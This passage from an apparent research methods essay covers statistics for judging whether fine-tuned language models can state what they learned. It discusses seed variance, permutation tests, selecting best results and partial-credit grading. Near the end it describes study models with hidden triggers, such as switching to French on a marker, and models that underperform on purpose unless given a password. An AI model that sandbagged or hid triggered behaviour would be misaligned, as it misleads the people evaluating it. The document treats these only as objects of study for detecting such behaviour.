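The ratio also depends on how much information the guesser has. The 1/19 applies to a model with no information about the name. If a model with only the information that the function subtracts a small number answered x − 1 half the time, the ratio would be 1.3. For x + 883, a model that had narrowed the constant to within 10 would guess it one time in 21, giving a ratio of about 10, but that model would already have learned most of the function.

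The success rate probably understates the ratio's numerator, because it averages over runs that learned the function and runs that didn't. If 80% of the runs learned x − 1 and the rest guessed at 1/19, those that learned it must have stated it about 80% of the time, and the ratio would be 15 instead of 12.

Multiplying the ratio again for every repeated answer is invalid because answers from the same model aren't independent evidence. Ten replies of "Paris" would give 1.9 to the tenth power, which is over 500. But if fine-tuning happened to leave the model with a habit of saying "Paris", all ten replies would come from that habit.

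### Why the training run is the unit of evidence

Suppose that researchers train R models and sample n answers from each. The variance of the average score is

between-run variance / R + within-run variance / (Rn)

The first term reflects differences between the trained models, and the second reflects chance in sampling their answers. More answers shrink only the second term. For example, assume a between-run standard deviation of 0.30 (a variance of 0.09) and a within-run variance of 0.25, the most that a right-or-wrong score can have:

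| Runs | Answers per run | Total answers | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.10 |

Collecting ten times as many answers from the same three models barely reduces the error, whereas using ten training runs nearly halves it with a third as many answers.

Treating the 300 answers in the first row as independent would give a standard error of 0.03. That is about right for a claim about how those three particular models answer, but six times too small for a claim about what this kind of training does. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) shows that the type of claim also matters when models attempt the same coding problems several times. Pooling all the attempts gave an interval about half as wide as it should have been for claims about new problems, but about twice as wide as necessary for claims about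 the problems in the test.

### How much real runs vary

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek. They trained one Qwen model three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-question test, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points and a range of 7.7. This variation was about twice the error from the choice of questions, and the range was larger than any effect of data or training recipe that they had measured. The variation between seeds invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

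The model from the low-scoring run also failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. Yet all three models reasoned in Greek, at similar length. So one measure can be stable across seeds while another measure of the same models varies.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos also calculated how many runs they would have needed. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference Δ at the 5% level, each group needs about

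2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

runs, where σ is the between-run standard deviation. That is 11 runs per group for their largest effect (6.3 points) and 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. With a standard deviation of 30 points, a difference of 60 points would require about 6 runs per group, and a difference of 30 points about 21. These numbers are rough because three runs say little about σ itself. The 95% interval around their estimate of 4.4 goes from 2.3 to 27.7.

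A standard deviation of 30 points between training runs is only slightly higher than one measured in a study of what models say about themselves. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic puzzles with a reward only for correct solutions, then measured how often the models admitted that a failed attempt had failed. Over 20 runs of a small Qwen model, the share of puzzles solved stayed between 34% and 49%, while the rate of admitting failure ranged from 26% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 19 points. Over 19 runs of a larger model, the standard deviation of the admission rate was 28 points.

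Feng and colleagues kept the seed fixed but split the training batches differently, which changes only tiny rounding errors, and the rate of admitting failure still ranged from 19% to 85%. Repeating a run with the same settings reproduced it exactly.

They think this happened because the reward did not constrain how the models reported failure. A test with the phrase "Thanks for the question" supports this. When nothing in training determined whether to use the phrase, its frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use it, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly at the end of training.

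Stating a learned function is similar, because training rewards correct outputs and doesn't directly train the statement. So it is reasonable to expect statements to vary more between runs than predictions do. But this is an extrapolation from reinforcement learning to ordinary fine-tuning, and smaller experiments by Feng and colleagues on Gemma and Phi models didn't show the same large spread.

Agarwal's recipe experiment had much steadier results. After fine-tuning on sample recipes, the model named an average of 0.16 banned ingredients over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.03. However, scores this close to zero have little room to vary. A different reward, tested on two seeds, produced an average of 0.76 with a standard deviation of 0.21.

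Many experiments on self-reports can't measure how results vary across training seeds. Atkinson and colleagues used one fixed seed for their models with 100 characters, and their error bars show variation between characters. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes 30 fine-tuned models, all trained with a single seed. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't estimate variance across seeds and cites consistent effects in five base models as partial evidence of robustness. This consistency helps, since a chance effect of one seed is unlikely to recur in five different models.

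### Intervals and comparisons with few runs

A bootstrap interval shows how much an average might change with another set of runs. The researcher draws R runs at random from the R available, allowing repeats, and averages their scores. After thousands of repetitions, the interval covers the middle 90% of these averages. Treutlein and colleagues computed 90% intervals this way, resampling whole fine-tuned models instead of individual answers.

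The bootstrap works poorly with three runs. For the three Greek scores, it gives an interval from 71.2 to 76.3. The standard t-interval, which allows for the uncertainty in estimating spread from so few runs, goes from 66.4 to 81.2, almost three times as wide. A bootstrap average can't fall outside the range of the observed runs, so if all three happen to do well, the interval doesn't allow for a bad run. The bootstrap also can't account for anything that was the same in every run, such as the five hidden cities.

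A comparison with control runs, such as models trained on shuffled data, can avoid assumptions about the spread. Suppose that there are k trained models and k controls, and every trained model scores higher than every control. If training made no difference, each way of dividing the 2k scores into two equal groups would be equally likely, and only one puts the k highest scores in the trained group. That is the smallest possible one-sided p-value:

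| Runs in each group | Possible divisions | Smallest p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 20 | 1/20 = 5% |
| 4 | 70 | 1/70 = 1.4% |
| 5 | 252 | 1/252 = 0.4% |

With three training runs per group, even a perfect result only just reaches the usual 5% significance threshold, and sampling more answers from each model wouldn't change that. The experiment with GPT-4 models that learned biased coins had four runs per group.

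*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) provides a real example, with five runs per group, of fine-tuning GPT-2 to shift its preference between two grammatical constructions. The shift was between 0.66 and 0.84 in the runs designed to strengthen the preference, and between −0.02 and 0.06 in the controls. The groups don't overlap, so a test that shuffled labels freely across all ten runs would give p = 1/252. But both groups used the same five seeds, so the runs are paired. A stricter test swaps labels only within pairs, which leaves 32 arrangements and a smallest possible p-value of 1/32, or about 3%.

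### Picking the best result

These calculations assume that the researchers chose the comparison before they saw the results. If they test nineteen functions independently at the 5% level and the model has learned none, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. A simple correction divides the threshold by nineteen, to 0.26%. With five trained models and five controls, no single function could then reach significance, because the smallest possible p-value is 0.4%. With six of each, the smallest is 1/924, or about 0.11%, which is below the threshold.

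Reporting the best of several seeds is just as misleading. If run scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.30, the best of ten runs will be about 0.46 above the average, so a method that works 30% of the time could appear to work 76% of the time.

Bozoukov and colleagues say they report the best single layer for each task, and they give no spread across seeds. On the insecure-code task, training that layer alone beat training all layers by three points. Choosing the best of dozens of layers could easily produce a gap of that size. Their perfect score on the risk task is harder to attribute to selection.

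Researchers can also make this choice earlier, when they look for settings that work. Atkinson and colleagues tried 15 random combinations of training settings on their largest Qwen model and kept the one with the best average of decision accuracy and report accuracy. The model later reached a report accuracy of 0.83, which shows that such training can produce good reports, but not how often it does. They say that they make no claim about all training regimes.

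Picking the best result is harmless when it favours the competing explanation. For the hidden cities, Treutlein and colleagues tested the model without fine-tuning with different numbers of examples in its prompt and reported its best score, which made fine-tuning's advantage harder to establish. They also show the scores for all nineteen functions, so readers can see the failure on x + 5 as well as the success on x − 1. Researchers can use half of the runs to choose the most promising functions or prompts, then report the scores for those on the other half.

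### Grades of evidence

The kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest, are roughly:

1. The model chooses the right option more often than chance. Popularity, elimination or knowing the output type could be enough.
2. The model writes the right answer without options, and does so more often for the right name than for other names. The name must then affect the answer, but partial knowledge could still explain it.
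3. The answer contains details that partial knowledge would rarely supply, such as the 883 in x + 883.
4. Separate training runs, with new names and new hidden values, also lead to specific, correct answers.
5. When the experimenter changes the function and trains again, the statement changes to match.

This order isn't strict. One statement of x + 883 is better evidence than ten runs in which the model answers "Paris", because each run gives the model another chance to guess a popular answer. Repetition doesn't reveal the mechanism either, since steering vectors from different seeds can look quite different.

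For the fifth grade, researchers could adapt the comparison between 0.7 and 0.8 coins to functions. They could train five models in which `kwoats` means x + 883 and five in which it means x − 551, keeping everything else the same, including the questions. If the answers followed the training data in all ten runs, neither a habit nor a hint in the question could explain them. The GPT-2 experiment did something similar with preferences instead of statements, and training designed to reverse the preference moved it in the opposite direction in all five runs.

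### Credit for partly right answers

Partial credit makes guessing easier, so the baseline has to use the same grading. For example, if any addition, such as x + 2, counts as partly right for x + 5, the swapped-name baseline should measure how often the model writes any addition for the names of other functions.

The same applies to approximate constants. If any answer within 10 of 883 counts as correct, a blind guess succeeds 21 times in 2,001, or about 1% of the time. If a model succeeds 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio is about 57, which is far below 1,000 but much higher than the 1.9 for Paris.

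Plunkett and colleagues scored reports about their invented agents by correlation, which is another form of partial credit. For GPT-4o, the 95% interval for the correlation was 0.02 to 0.19 before fine-tuning and 0.47 to 0.62 after. The intervals are far apart, although few of the reported weights can have been exactly right.

A correlation for a single agent means little, because with only five weights, random reports produce correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.5. Averaging over 100 agents reduces this to about 0.05. The average of 0.25 that Atkinson and colleagues found for their early, "unfaithful" checkpoint is therefore too high to be chance, so the model may already have been reporting a little of what it had learned. Correlation also ignores scale, so a model that reported every weight at half its true size would still score 1.

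Partial credit is riskier when the grader checks only the general idea. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, trained adapters that make a model describe its hidden behaviour. One model replied in French whenever the prompt contained a certain marker. The grader's target description mentioned only the switch to French, so a report that invented the trigger could still count as correct. This grading is reasonable for finding out whether the model switches languages, but it doesn't show that the model can state the whole rule.

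A report can also get the general structure right by repeating a pattern from training. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes an adapter trained on many examples of models that deliberately underperform unless the user gives a password. When applied to two new models that underperformed in a different way, it mostly produced descriptions like those in its training examples, with passwords and question topics that didn't match. The adapter may have detected some kind of underperformance, but to credit it for that, researchers would need to know how often it makes the same claim about models that don't underperform. Kutsyk and Zieliński included one model with no hidden behaviour as a control for this kind of false report.

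### What a failure to state the function shows

The likelihood ratio for a failure is (1 − a)/(1 − b), where a is the probability that a model states the function after learning it and b is the probability that it does so by guessing. For x + 883 with a at 50%, this ratio is 0.5, so one failure lowers the probability that the model learned the function from 50% to 33%. If a is only 5%, the ratio is 0.95 and a failure is very weak evidence, although a success would still be strong evidence, with a ratio of 100.

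It takes many failed training runs to show that a method rarely works. Even if 63% of runs led to a correct statement, three runs in a row would all fail about 5% of the time, so three failures can't rule out that the method usually works. Ten failures would rule out a success rate above about 26% at the same 5% level.

Sometimes a model fails to state a function because it never learned it. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) reports on generative models trained on data that follow a parity rule. On a version near the limit of what one type of model could learn, only one of three runs learned the rule, even with 65,536 examples. Asking the other two to state the rule would not have tested verbalization, because they had not learned it. Researchers therefore need to check each run's predictions on new inputs before they interpret a failure to state the rule.

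Even when a model predicts well, its failure to state the function might come from the question or the training method, as when Wang and colleagues trained every layer of Gemma instead of one.

A positive control can show whether a test is able to detect the knowledge at all. Agarwal supplemented the recipe data with 20 examples in which the model answered questions about itself by naming all five banned ingredients. The fine-tuned model still didn't name them when asked which ingredients it would avoid. Because it failed even after training on the answer, its failure without those examples is weak evidence that it hadn't worked out the ban from the recipes.

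The failure on x + 5 is more informative, because the same GPT-3.5 models could define other functions when asked the same question. They understood the question and could write a definition in the right form, so their near misses suggest that they lacked only the correct constant.
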